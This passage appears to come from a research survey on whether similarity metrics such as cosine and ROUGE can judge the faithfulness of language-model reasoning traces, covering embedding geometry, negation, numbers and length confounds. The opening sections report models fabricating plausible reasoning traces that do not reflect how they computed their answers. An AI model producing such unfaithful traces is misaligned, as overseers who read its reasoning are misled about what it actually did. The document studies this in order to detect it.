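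Two models could produce the same traces and answers equally often, even if one works out its answer in the trace and the other computes its answer directly from the prompt, then writes a trace to support it. Collecting more traces therefore doesn't help tell them apart. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two routes by which information can reach the answer, either from the prompt through the trace or directly from the prompt. A model that uses the direct route can still write traces that predict its answers perfectly, so that the prompt adds no information about the answer once the trace is known. The direct route can be detected only by changing the trace and finding that the answer stays the same, which is why Jia and colleagues hold that transcripts alone can't show whether a model uses its trace.

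Such cases also occur in real models. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the model fabricating a plausible chain of reasoning to support a given answer. The fabrication was visible in their map of the model's internal steps but not in the text.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic school mathematics, where a program can check every step, and in one version paired each training problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. These models still correctly answered 82 percent of new problems that were no longer than those in training, but none of their traces was a valid solution. They solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 20 percent of those with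 fifteen, where always answering zero would score about 15 percent. The traces named quantities from other problems, so the models must have worked out the easy answers in a way the text did not show.

A similarity score could support a conclusion about a model's computation if researchers also assumed that the trace determines the relevant feature of that computation. For example, if the conclusion is about whether the model relied on a document, a computation that relied on it and one that didn't must never produce the same trace. Because real pairs of traces almost never score exactly 1, researchers would need the stronger assumption that traces with high similarity scores come from computations that match in this respect.

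The assumption can hold even when a trace is incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any verbal account of a highly parallel computation must compress and select, so an omission alone does not make a trace unfaithful. But researchers can't verify the assumption by reading a trace. *SIFT* (2026), which develops a detector of unfaithful traces, holds that researchers can only approximate faithfulness, for example by planting a decisive cue that the trace leaves out or through expert audits.

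Looking inside a network can also leave more than one explanation of how it computes its answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every candidate explanation of how they computed simple logical functions, and found that several incompatible algorithms passed the standard tests for the same network. Anyone who claims that two computations are "the same" therefore also needs to state the level of description.

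Overlap scores can also fail to reflect differences in the stated argument, because they discard part of the text. ROUGE-1 ignores word order. "My memory outweighs the document" and "The document outweighs my memory" contain the same five words and have a ROUGE-1 score of 1, so no threshold on that score could separate the two claims. ROUGE-2 falls to 0.50 for this pair, but it would also fall if the words were reordered without changing the meaning.

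### Rescaling an embedding

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two embeddings, but training does not always determine that angle. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for some matrix factorization models, which recommender systems use to predict what a user will like. Such a model learns a vector for each user and each item, and its prediction is the dot product of the user's and item's vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula.

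Let X be the table of users' past choices. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. Now choose a diagonal matrix D, which multiplies each learned dimension by its own nonzero factor. Replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. The factors cancel in every prediction:

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^{\top} = A D D^{-1} B^{\top} = AB^{\top}$$

The scaling factors don't cancel when comparing two items. The dot products between items change from BBᵀ to BD⁻²Bᵀ. Dividing by the vectors' new lengths doesn't restore the old cosines, because the rescaling has changed the vectors' directions.

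An invented example has two items and one user. Each row rescales the second dimension of the item vectors and applies the opposite change to the user vector.

| Second item dimension | Item vectors | User vector | Predictions | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| halved | (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) | (3, 2) | 4 and 2 | 0.6 |
| doubled | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | (3, 0.5) | 4 and 2 | −0.6 |

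All three models make the same predictions, so the predictions can't show which cosine is right.

Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the penalty that it uses to keep the numbers small. Steck and colleagues compared two common objectives:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \lVert X - XAB^{\top}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^{\top}\rVert^2$$

$$\min_{A,B}\ \lVert X - XAB^{\top}\rVert^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert XA\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2\big)$$

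The upper objective depends only on the product ABᵀ, so every choice of the rescaling matrix D does equally well. If the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. The lower objective penalizes the user and item vectors separately, so they can no longer be rescaled freely and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

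These derivations hold for linear models. For deep networks, Steck and colleagues only say they expect similar or larger problems, because training usually combines several penalties, which may scale each layer differently. They recommend training a model directly for cosine similarity, or projecting the embeddings back into the original data space before comparing them.

Bouhsine (2026) replied with *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, arguing that the training objective is at fault. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, most rescalings are ruled out because they would change those lengths. Normalizing the vectors after training doesn't help, since the arbitrary scaling has already altered their directions. Bouhsine's proof requires the items to be sufficiently varied, and the two items in the table are not. After they are shrunk to length 1, they can still be rescaled to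 about (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0. This exception is unlikely to matter with thousands of items.

The reply is relevant here because many sentence encoders, including the Sentence-BERT family, are trained for comparison by cosine. The angles between their embeddings are therefore not arbitrary in the sense that Steck and colleagues describe. They may still not measure agreement between arguments, because the training determines which texts count as similar.

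The problem is more serious for researchers who take embeddings from a model trained for something else. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extended the argument from diagonal matrices to any invertible matrix D. If a hidden layer produces a vector h and the next layer multiplies it by W, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged:

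$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) = Wh$$

Cain inserted such transformations into two small trained image classifiers. In the one for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same while the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In the other, for colour photographs, a stronger transformation changed the nearest neighbour of 37 percent of the images. Cain did not test a large language model, where normalization layers and other connections may restrict which transformations are possible.

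*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) presents a theorem about a class of language models that includes GPT-2. If two such models assign the same probabilities to every output, their final-layer representations can differ only by an invertible linear map. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives the theorem's condition, roughly that the vectors must vary in every dimension of the space. An invertible linear map can change the angles between vectors, so a model's predictions determine a great deal about its representations, but not those angles.

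A published encoder has fixed weights, so it always gives the same two traces the same cosine. However, the meaning of that score is ambiguous, because another model with identical predictions could have given a different one.

### The narrow cone

Even when training determines the cosines, they may all be close to 1. Researchers call an embedding space anisotropic when its vectors lie in a narrow cone, which can give unrelated texts a high cosine. Adding the same vector to every embedding can alone produce this effect. For example, the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), whose cosine is 0.96.

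*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarizes research that found such a shift in the word vectors of language models and traced it to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. The cause is less settled in sentence encoders. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a dispute over whether the cone itself causes poor similarity scores or is a symptom of other biases, such as word frequency.

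*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested when the crowding matters. The study applied 19 metrics to 19 encoders on seven sets of sentence pairs and correlated the scores with labels for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. It classed an encoder as crowded if one coordinate held more than 1 percent of the total variance. In GPT-2, the extreme case, one coordinate held 41 percent, and random sentence pairs had a mean cosine of 0.996. For a version of MiniLM, the encoder family in the flip-pair study, the mean cosine was 0.018.

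The best alternative improved on cosine's correlation by an average of 0.001 on the ten well-spread encoders and 0.055 on the nine crowded ones. A metric that compares the rank order of the coordinates gained nearly as much on the crowded encoders (0.053). Ranks help because a very large coordinate can dominate the sum in a cosine, but in a ranking it counts only as the largest one.

Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, cosine's mean correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10 percent. This is good evidence that the dominant directions are responsible for most of that advantage, though Parupudi notes that removing them also removes anything else they encode. On well-spread encoders, removing the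 top ten directions made cosine slightly worse.

An encoder can have a high baseline similarity without having a crowded space. E5-large gave random pairs a mean cosine of 0.696, but its variance was well spread, and Parupudi places it among the encoders for which cosine was the best choice. Cosines from such an encoder can rank pairs sensibly even though a score of 0.70 does not indicate similarity. Averaged BERT, which Tajik and colleagues used for their tutoring traces, falls just on the crowded side.

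A better metric can't recover information that the encoder never captured. For the well-spread encoders, cosine scores had a mean correlation of 0.59 with the labels on a test of recognizing duplicate Quora questions. The mean correlation was 0.24 on PAWS, a paraphrase test whose misleading pairs are made by scrambling words, and no alternative metric improved it. Parupudi's texts were all short, so the study doesn't show how the metrics perform on long traces.

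### Close vectors and shared information

If cosine measured how much information two embeddings share, embeddings that serve equally well on many tasks should generally be close. Nastase and Merlo (2025) examined this in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*. Using four models related to BERT, they embedded each sentence in three ways: by averaging its token vectors, by taking the vector of a special token that stands for the whole input, and by taking the vector of one random token. They then trained simple classifiers on each kind of embedding for 216 tasks, mostly about grammar and meaning.

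For the model Electra, the averaged vector and the special-token vector of the same sentence were almost orthogonal, with a cosine near zero. Yet they scored 0.97 and 0.92 on a test of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", not "these book"). RoBERTa's two vectors were close together but scored 0.66 and 0.34 on the same test. A system trained to recognize phrase structure from one kind of Electra embedding also worked on the other kinds, so the nearly orthogonal vectors encoded that structure in much the same way.

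This is a clear counterexample to the general assumption that distance reflects shared information, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning traces. Nastase and Merlo deliberately left out encoders fine-tuned for similarity. They also compared different kinds of vector for one sentence, whereas trace studies apply one encoder in the same way to two texts. A common shift between the two kinds of vector could lower their cosine without affecting what they encode.

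### Dilution

Whole-trace similarity has a limitation that would remain even if an encoder represented every step perfectly. Suppose a trace has n steps whose embeddings are mutually orthogonal and have length 1, and the embedding of the trace is their mean. Suppose we then replace one step with another whose embedding is orthogonal to all the rest.

The old and new traces share n − 1 steps. Each shared step contributes 1/n² to the dot product of the two means, and every other pair of steps contributes zero, so the dot product is (n − 1)/n². Each mean has a squared length of 1/n. Therefore:

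$$\cos = \frac{(n-1)/n^2}{1/n} = \frac{n-1}{n}$$

A ten-step trace with one entirely different step scores 0.90 against the original, and a forty-step trace with one such step scores 0.975. Even if the encoder gave the new step the opposite vector to the step it replaced, the ten-step trace would still score 0.80.

Steps in a real trace concern the same question, so they are unlikely to be orthogonal. Let any two distinct steps in a trace have cosine r, and let the replacement have cosine c with the step it replaces and r with the others. The same calculation then gives:

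$$\cos = 1 - \frac{1-c}{n\,[1+(n-1)\,r]}$$

The last column below represents a replacement whose embedding is very similar to that of the original step, as it might be if the only change were an added "not".

| Steps | r = 0, c = 0 | r = 0.5, c = 0.5 | r = 0.5, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| 40 | 0.975 | 0.9994 | 0.9999 |

When the steps resemble each other, the drop in cosine is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the number of steps, because in a longer trace the new step is a smaller share of the whole and the shared direction makes up more of the mean. In the five-step case with r and c at 0.5, one entirely new step lowers the cosine by 0.033, which equals the gap between flip pairs and same-answer pairs in Jeripity Venkata's study. The match is a coincidence, since real flip pairs also vary in wording throughout, but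 it shows that a gap this small is compatible with a complete change in one decisive step.

Overlap scores also change little when long traces differ by a single word. If two traces of 180 words differ in one word, their ROUGE-1 score is 179/180, or 0.994, whether that word is "not" or "quite". Matching individual steps avoids averaging over the whole trace but has its own difficulties.

Real encoders only approximate this model because they process the whole text at once. A "not" in one step can change the vectors of words in other steps, so the final embedding is not a plain mean of separately embedded steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that the more diverse a set of sentences is, the further their exact average lies from each of them. If ten sentences have orthogonal embeddings, each has a cosine of only 0.32 with the average.

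Gao and colleagues then tested the encoder bge-large on 600 groups of ten sentences from scientific papers, embedding each group as one text and each sentence separately. The diversity of the sentences and their distance from the whole group had a rank correlation of 0.88. The tendency therefore holds for a real encoder, but the exact values in the table may not.

Averaging also makes the narrow cone worse in long texts. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a shared vector μ plus independent noise, with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. For texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately:

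$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a/m}\,\sqrt{1+a/n}}, \qquad a = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

Longer texts average out more of the noise but keep all of μ, so the cosine rises with length. Mitra and Kumar confirmed the pattern with random vectors that had no meaning. With the values in their simulation, the formula gives 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens and 0.79 if one of them is lengthened to 333 tokens. In this model, everything specific to a text counts as noise, so controlled tests are needed to measure how large the effect is in real text.

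If an encoder truncates its input at a length limit, two traces that are identical up to that limit have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, even if they differ at a decisive step after it.

### From proofs to measurements

The non-identification argument applies to every possible text-similarity metric. The results on rescaling and dilution depend on a particular training objective or on exact averaging, so researchers who rely on them have to check how well those conditions describe their encoder.

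The dilution formula also shows which quantities to measure. The most important is c, the cosine between a step and a version of it with the opposite meaning. No theorem gives the value of c, and if it is close to 1, even step-level similarity will barely change when a step's meaning is reversed. The typical cosine between steps of one trace, r, determines how much of any change appears in a whole-trace score.

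A small drop in the score may still be detectable if scores for repeated samples from one prompt vary by even less. If they vary by more, averaging over many pairs could still reveal the drop, as long as the pairs being compared don't differ systematically in anything else that affects the score.

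## Controlled edits that change meaning: negation and numbers

Researchers change only one element of a reasoning step to reverse or alter its meaning, then measure the cosine between the edited text and the original. They also score a rewording that preserves the meaning. If the negated sentence has a cosine of 0.95 with the original and the rewording only 0.90, the metric has ranked the two pairs in the wrong order.

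### Negation

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) includes an example based on a sentence from US federal regulations, which states that additional funding "may be available" for a grants programme. Under the encoder SONAR, adding "very well" after "may" gave a cosine similarity to the original of 0.96, while adding "not" gave 0.98, so the negated sentence scored as closer than the harmless variant. This is only one sentence, though, and the negation does not cleanly reverse its meaning, because funding that may be available may also not be available. The harmless edit also inserted two words and the negation only one.

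*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019) compared three groups of sentence pairs. With the model sent2vec, the mean cosine was 0.706 for 11 pairs that experts had rated highly similar, 0.967 for 13 negated pairs, and 0.983 for seven pairs that differed by an antonym. All six models scored the contradictory pairs higher than the similar ones. The groups were too small for a significance test, but even the model that best matched the experts' ratings overall (r = 0.819) made this error, so a good benchmark result doesn't guarantee that a model detects negation.

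Newer encoders handle negation better, but not reliably. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight recent general-purpose encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Cao negated the first sentence of each pair with a program from *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023). For pairs rated nearly equivalent, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation 77 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). For pairs rated only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time. The encoders therefore scored a negation about as similar to the original as a sentence that people judged to differ in some important detail.

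In a harder test, SemAntoNeg, encoders must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that mix negations with antonyms, so two changes can cancel out. The eight encoders averaged 59 percent. Two older ones scored 31 and 35 percent, about the same as guessing.

### Separating meaning from wording

In nearly all these tests, the edit that changed the meaning also changed fewer words than the harmless rewording did. A metric that measured only wording would therefore fail them, but so might a metric that registered meaning and gave more weight to wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two by pairing each original with four variants. For the invented original "Trust the document over memory", they might be:

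| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | "Trust the document above memory." | "Where the two conflict, the written record wins." |
| Opposite instruction | "Trust memory over the document." | "If they disagree, go with what you recall." |

Frias measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with different meanings. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the metric ranks every such comparison backwards. The study tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks. A naive test, in which every pair with reversed meaning has similar wording and every pair with the same meaning has different wording, gave an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task. When the amount of shared wording was held equal, the same configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.815. The best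 two, bge and mxbai, scored 0.79 to 0.90 when complete reversals were compared with paraphrases that had equal word overlap.

Some encoders therefore do detect a reversal. Example traces A, B and C also have the naive pattern, so a test that used only such traces would make an encoder look worse than it is.

However, researchers who score natural texts don't have matched wording. Without it, reversing the meaning moved the embedding less than a full restatement did in all 180 cases. With matched wording, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The best threshold for separating same from opposite meanings also shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 between close and distant wording, so no single threshold worked well for both.

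Frias also audited a production tool that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning, flagging it if the cosine falls below 0.60. The tool flagged none of the 15 faithful rewrites and none of the 56 that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Its scores ranked negations slightly worse than chance, and did much worse on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should". Part of that failure may again come from unequal wording, which Frias did not match in this audit. The matched test is also limited, with ten pairs per cell, one annotator, and short instructions generated by one model.

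In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted one word at a random position in each sentence, either "not" or an article such as "the". They then measured how much the cosine similarities to the original sentences overlapped between the two kinds of edit (0 means fully separate, 1 identical). The Dutch encoder GroNLP separated the two distributions almost completely on short Dutch descriptions of job skills, with an overlap of 0.02. With the older method FastText, negated sentences stayed closer to the original than sentences with an extra article. Many of the edited sentences were ungrammatical, so the absolute figures are hard to apply to normal prose. The effect of sentence length is more useful here. For the encoder LaBSE on English web text, the overlap rose from 0.36 for short sentences to 0.56 when longer ones were included.

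An encoder may also detect that a text contains a negation without capturing what is negated. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested the text side of models that match descriptions to audio. It reports a similarity of 0.90 under the model WAVE-7B between two descriptions that differ only in which sound is negated. An analogous pair in a reasoning trace would be "the document is reliable but my memory is not" and "my memory is reliable but the document is not". Audio encoders are a different kind of model, so this result doesn't show how text encoders would score such pairs, but it is a reason to include them in a test.

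### Numbers

Many traces differ only in a number. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in their number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a stake of 20 percent and the other 5 percent. An encoder passes if it places the question closer to the correct answer than to the wrong one. Across 13 encoders and 18 number formats, accuracy averaged 54 percent, where guessing would give 50. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56 percent and the others 51. Accuracy was 62 percent for numbers such as 0.8 and 50 percent for four-digit integers.

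This task requires an encoder to compare magnitudes, not just detect that two numbers differ. A second experiment is closer to comparing two traces that contain different values. Deng and colleagues put every integer from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder's stake and compared neighbouring versions under Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The cosines were close to 1, while the same numbers without the sentence had clearly lower and more varied scores. The sentence determined most of the embedding, so the number had little influence. Cutting the context from the questions ("Which number is above 200?") also generally raised accuracy on the main task.

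Encoders are also sensitive to how a number is written. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 encoders on lengths, masses, volumes and times. In two widely used ones, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". They also compared 100 random numbers and correlated the cosine similarities with numerical closeness and with string similarity, measured by edit distance. In 19 of the 24 encoders, the correlation with string similarity was stronger. For Google's embeddinggemma, the rank correlations (Kendall's τ) were 0.52 with string similarity and 0.03 with numerical closeness. MiniLM, the encoder in the flip-pair study, was one of the five exceptions, though its correlation with numerical closeness was only 0.28.

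Even an encoder that represented magnitude perfectly would not be enough for comparing reasoning traces, because it would give an off-by-one error a high similarity score. A trace that computes 56 makes a different claim from one that computes 57, however close the values, while "2 kilometres" and "2,000 metres" are the same claim. An encoder that tracks digits would also give 1930 and 1932 a high score, and it might fail to represent the two distances as equal.

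*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contains a small example of such a trace. A shopper buys four apples at $2 and two oranges at $3. The correct solution adds $8 and $6 to get $14. The altered solution gives $5 for the oranges and $13 for the total, and is otherwise identical. Nine of the 12 words and numbers in each solution match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.75. In a long trace, the same three changes would leave it close to 1. A high score is reasonable for comparing method, which is the same in both solutions, but misleading for judging whether the two traces contain the same claims or whether the second supports its answer.

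### What the training rewards

Most current encoders learn by contrastive training. Each text t comes with a partner p, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and training makes their cosine high relative to the cosines between t and other texts q₁, q₂ and so on. A common objective is to minimize

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(t,p)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(t,p)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(t,q_j)/\tau}}$$

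where τ is a small positive constant. If the other texts are a random selection, nearly all of them concern different topics, so an encoder can make L small by grouping texts by topic. The negation of t does not appear in the formula unless someone adds it as one of the q's, and neither does a copy of t with one digit changed. Training then has little reason to move either of them away from t. Opitz and Michail suspect that this is why encoders handle quantities badly. Blagec and colleagues gave a similar explanation for older models, which learn from the words around each word and so place antonyms close together, because antonyms occur in the same contexts.

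If this explanation is right, adding negated sentences to the training data should make an encoder sensitive to negation but not necessarily to numbers. Anschütz and colleagues ran roughly this experiment. They built CANNOT, a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half negated and half equivalent, and used it to fine-tune the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 with an objective that pushes negated sentences away from the originals. The sensitivities in the table measure how far a score falls when a particular kind of error is added to a translation.

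| Measure | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Sensitivity to antonyms | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Sensitivity to replaced numbers | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Retrieval score | 43.1 | 36.1 |
| Classification score | 65.1 | 70.8 |

The result fits the prediction well. Sensitivity to negation more than quadrupled, while sensitivity to numbers hardly changed. The gain partly carried over to antonyms, some of which were in the training data. NegBLEURT, a separate metric that Anschütz and colleagues trained on the same data, has a sensitivity of 0.93 to negation but only 0.09 to replaced numbers.

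The drop in retrieval performance may explain why developers don't train every encoder this way. A search engine should usually return a passage on the right topic even if it contradicts the query. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) also reports worse retrieval after training encoders to reject texts with similar wording but different meaning.

### Encoded but poorly weighted

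Embeddings may contain information about negation that plain cosine gives too little weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) supports this for a model that matches text to images. The difference between the embeddings of "X" and "not X" was 31 percent as long as the embedding itself, and these difference vectors pointed in similar directions for different concepts, with a mean cosine of 0.62. If two embeddings have equal length and their difference is a fraction δ of that length, their cosine is 1 − δ²/2. With δ = 0.31, the cosine is 0.95, so negation can change an embedding substantially and consistently while barely lowering the cosine.

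Cao's remedy gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that help to separate negations, without retraining the encoder. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so the difference between a text's similarity to its paraphrase and its similarity to its negation is also such a sum. Cao averages each dimension's contribution to that difference, $\bar{v}_k$, over a set of examples and gives the dimension a weight proportional to $e^{a\bar{v}_k}$, where $a$ controls the strength of the correction. For example, if a statement has the toy embedding (10, 1) and its negation has (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98. Multiplying the second dimension by 5 lowers it to 0.60.

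A simple correction trained on only 200 examples from SemAntoNeg raised the eight encoders' average accuracy on the remaining examples from 59 to 74 percent. The accuracy of gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, an encoder built on a large language model, rose from 82 to 87 percent. These gains show that encoders do not ignore negation altogether. But weights that Cao learned from simple negations improved accuracy on SemAntoNeg by only 2.4 points, so the correction depends on training examples similar to the ones it is applied to. Frias found a similar problem with a gate that combined cosine with word overlap. It scored 0.750 on one set of texts and 0.533, close to chance, on a set written in a separate session.

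The evidence on numbers is less clear. Opitz and Michail trained a linear model to predict physical closeness from the differences between embeddings, so it could give more weight to any useful dimension. On new examples, the average correlation rose only from 0.33 to 0.36 and no encoder exceeded 0.52, which is evidence that simply reweighting the dimensions is not enough.

Deng and colleagues tried to predict the number in an answer from its embedding by linear regression, and concluded that the older encoders made this easier. However, their adjusted R² values run from 1.01 to 4.98, and the statistic normally cannot exceed 1. For n test cases and p dimensions it is

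$$1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

When there are more dimensions than test cases, the fraction is negative, and worse predictions produce *higher* values. With 300 test cases (30% of 1,000 answers), the 1.01 of most encoders built on language models corresponds to an ordinary R² of about 0.87, and MiniLM's 4.98 corresponds to −0.13. The newer encoders would then preserve the number rather well, although the rest of the sentence may also have helped to predict it.

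Even if reweighting works, it produces a new metric that needs its own validation. It doesn't change the meaning of scores already computed with an unmodified encoder and plain cosine similarity, as in the flip-pair study.

### From sentences to traces

Sentence-level failures apply most directly to step-level similarity. If an encoder gives "withhold" and "administer" a cosine of 0.96, step matching will pair a claim with its reversal and count them as nearly the same. A single edit is even harder to detect in a whole trace because the surrounding text dilutes it. The length and context effects that Keuren and Deng and their colleagues measured are consistent with this, but their longest texts were sentences, and an encoder may process several pages differently.

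Researchers can run the same kind of test on complete traces. The shopping example comes from a prompt that asks a language model to insert one subtle error into a correct solution and keep all other steps identical. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a prompt for a second kind of edit, which asks the model to introduce an error in one to four places, update the later calculations to fit, and keep most of the wording. The resulting trace is coherent but ends in a different answer. Both kinds of edit could serve as positive controls for a similarity metric. Following Frias, researchers would need to pair each faulty trace with one that has as many words changed in the same places but keeps the original meaning, so that a lower score for the faulty trace could not come from wording alone.

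Edited traces differ from natural ones, in which a model that reaches the opposite conclusion often also adds reasons, drops facts and restates its answer. Together these changes can clearly lower the score, as they did for GPT-4o's flip pairs. An encoder that fails on an isolated "not" may therefore still tell many natural pairs apart. An encoder may also pass every sentence test but miss a change in how distant steps support each other. Edits can show that a metric can miss a reversal and how little its score can change, but not how often natural traces with different arguments receive high scores.

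## Controlled tests of text length

Differences in length can change a similarity score even when the argument stays the same. One trace may be longer than another because the model is wordier, the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, or the language needs more tokens. If a metric responds to length, researchers can easily mistake such differences for a change in reasoning. A metric can also miss a real change, since adding a "not" to a reasoning step can reverse its meaning but barely change its cosine similarity to the original.

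### The same comments at different lengths

Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, and computed the mean cosine similarity over all pairs at each length. Under DeBERTa, the mean rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. Under BGE, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, so training an encoder for sentence similarity doesn't by itself stop the mean from rising with length. Under mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend.

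Uncut comments followed the same pattern. With DeBERTa, random pairs had an average similarity of 0.879 when both comments had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120. Longer comments tended to have embeddings closer to the average direction of the whole collection, as Mitra and Kumar's formula for averaged token vectors would predict.

### How length produced a false finding

Liu reported in an earlier study that conservatives' comments in the forum r/AskConservatives became more alike, measured by mean cosine similarity under DeBERTa, after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Liberals' comments in r/AskALiberal changed far less. But the conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments score as less alike under DeBERTa, so the similarity score fell while the comments shrank and levelled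 off when they stopped. The statistical model projected the earlier fall beyond 2022, and compared with that projection, the levelling-off looked like a rise.

Liu and Shu tested this explanation with a length-only placebo. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months, and repeated the analysis 50 times. The replacements preserved each month's mix of lengths but not its topics, authors or politics. The difference between the two camps was 0.0089 in the real data and averaged 0.0072 in the placebo runs, so length alone reproduced 81 percent of it.

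Short and long comments may discuss different things, so the placebo doesn't completely isolate length. Liu and Shu therefore also ran a simulation with fixed content. They took 8,000 long comments and built every month of both series from them, cutting each comment to a length drawn from the real distribution for that group and month. This reproduced 78 percent of the difference under DeBERTa, 96 percent under BGE, and all of it under mpnet, where the difference was small to begin with. An encoder whose scores barely change in a truncation test can therefore still produce a slight length effect.

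The same error can occur when texts get longer. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, similarity under DeBERTa rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after November 2022, which could be mistaken for the influence of ChatGPT. The placebo rose by 1.9 on one site and 2.1 on the other, because answers had grown by an average of 6 and 15 words.

These effects may be larger or smaller in reasoning traces. Liu and Shu averaged over comments on many topics, whereas trace studies usually compare two answers to one question. They cut Reddit comments to set lengths of up to 200 words, and many traces are far longer. Their three encoders also behaved too differently to predict how MiniLM, the encoder in the flip-pair study, would respond to length. As with comments, the error arises only if the encoder responds to length and the groups of traces differ in length. Flip pairs and same-answer pairs come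 from the same two prompts, so their lengths may well be similar. Internal thinking and visible reasoning are more likely to differ in length, so the error is more likely when comparing them.

Tajik and colleagues compared tutoring traces using averaged BERT embeddings. Like DeBERTa, BERT had no training in comparing sentences. The mean cosine was 0.053 higher when the agents' labels matched, but Liu and Shu produced a larger gap, 0.064, by changing only where they cut each comment. If agents who disagreed also wrote shorter traces, length could explain part of the 0.053 difference.

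### Correcting for length

Liu and Shu prefer to correct for length by comparing texts only with others of similar length. They divided the comments into five equal groups by word count, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, computed the mean cosine within each group, and averaged the five results with equal weight. Under DeBERTa, the difference between the camps fell from 3.96 standard deviations of the monthly series (p = 0.021) to 1.09 (p = 0.26).

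This doesn't rule out a remaining difference, and Liu and Shu chose the correction after they had seen the problem. But the original p-value was weak evidence, because in simulated series with no change in length, the same test found a significant effect in 10 to 15 percent of runs instead of the expected 5 percent.

Both lengths matter when comparing a pair of traces, so researchers would need a group for each combination, such as short with short or short with long. Three length classes give six combinations, so the 71 flip pairs would average only about 12 per group. The approach therefore needs larger samples than that study had.

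Centering, a common alternative, subtracts the collection's average embedding from each embedding to remove what all the texts share. It did not remove the effect of length here. After centering, the truncated comments' mean cosine under DeBERTa was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150.

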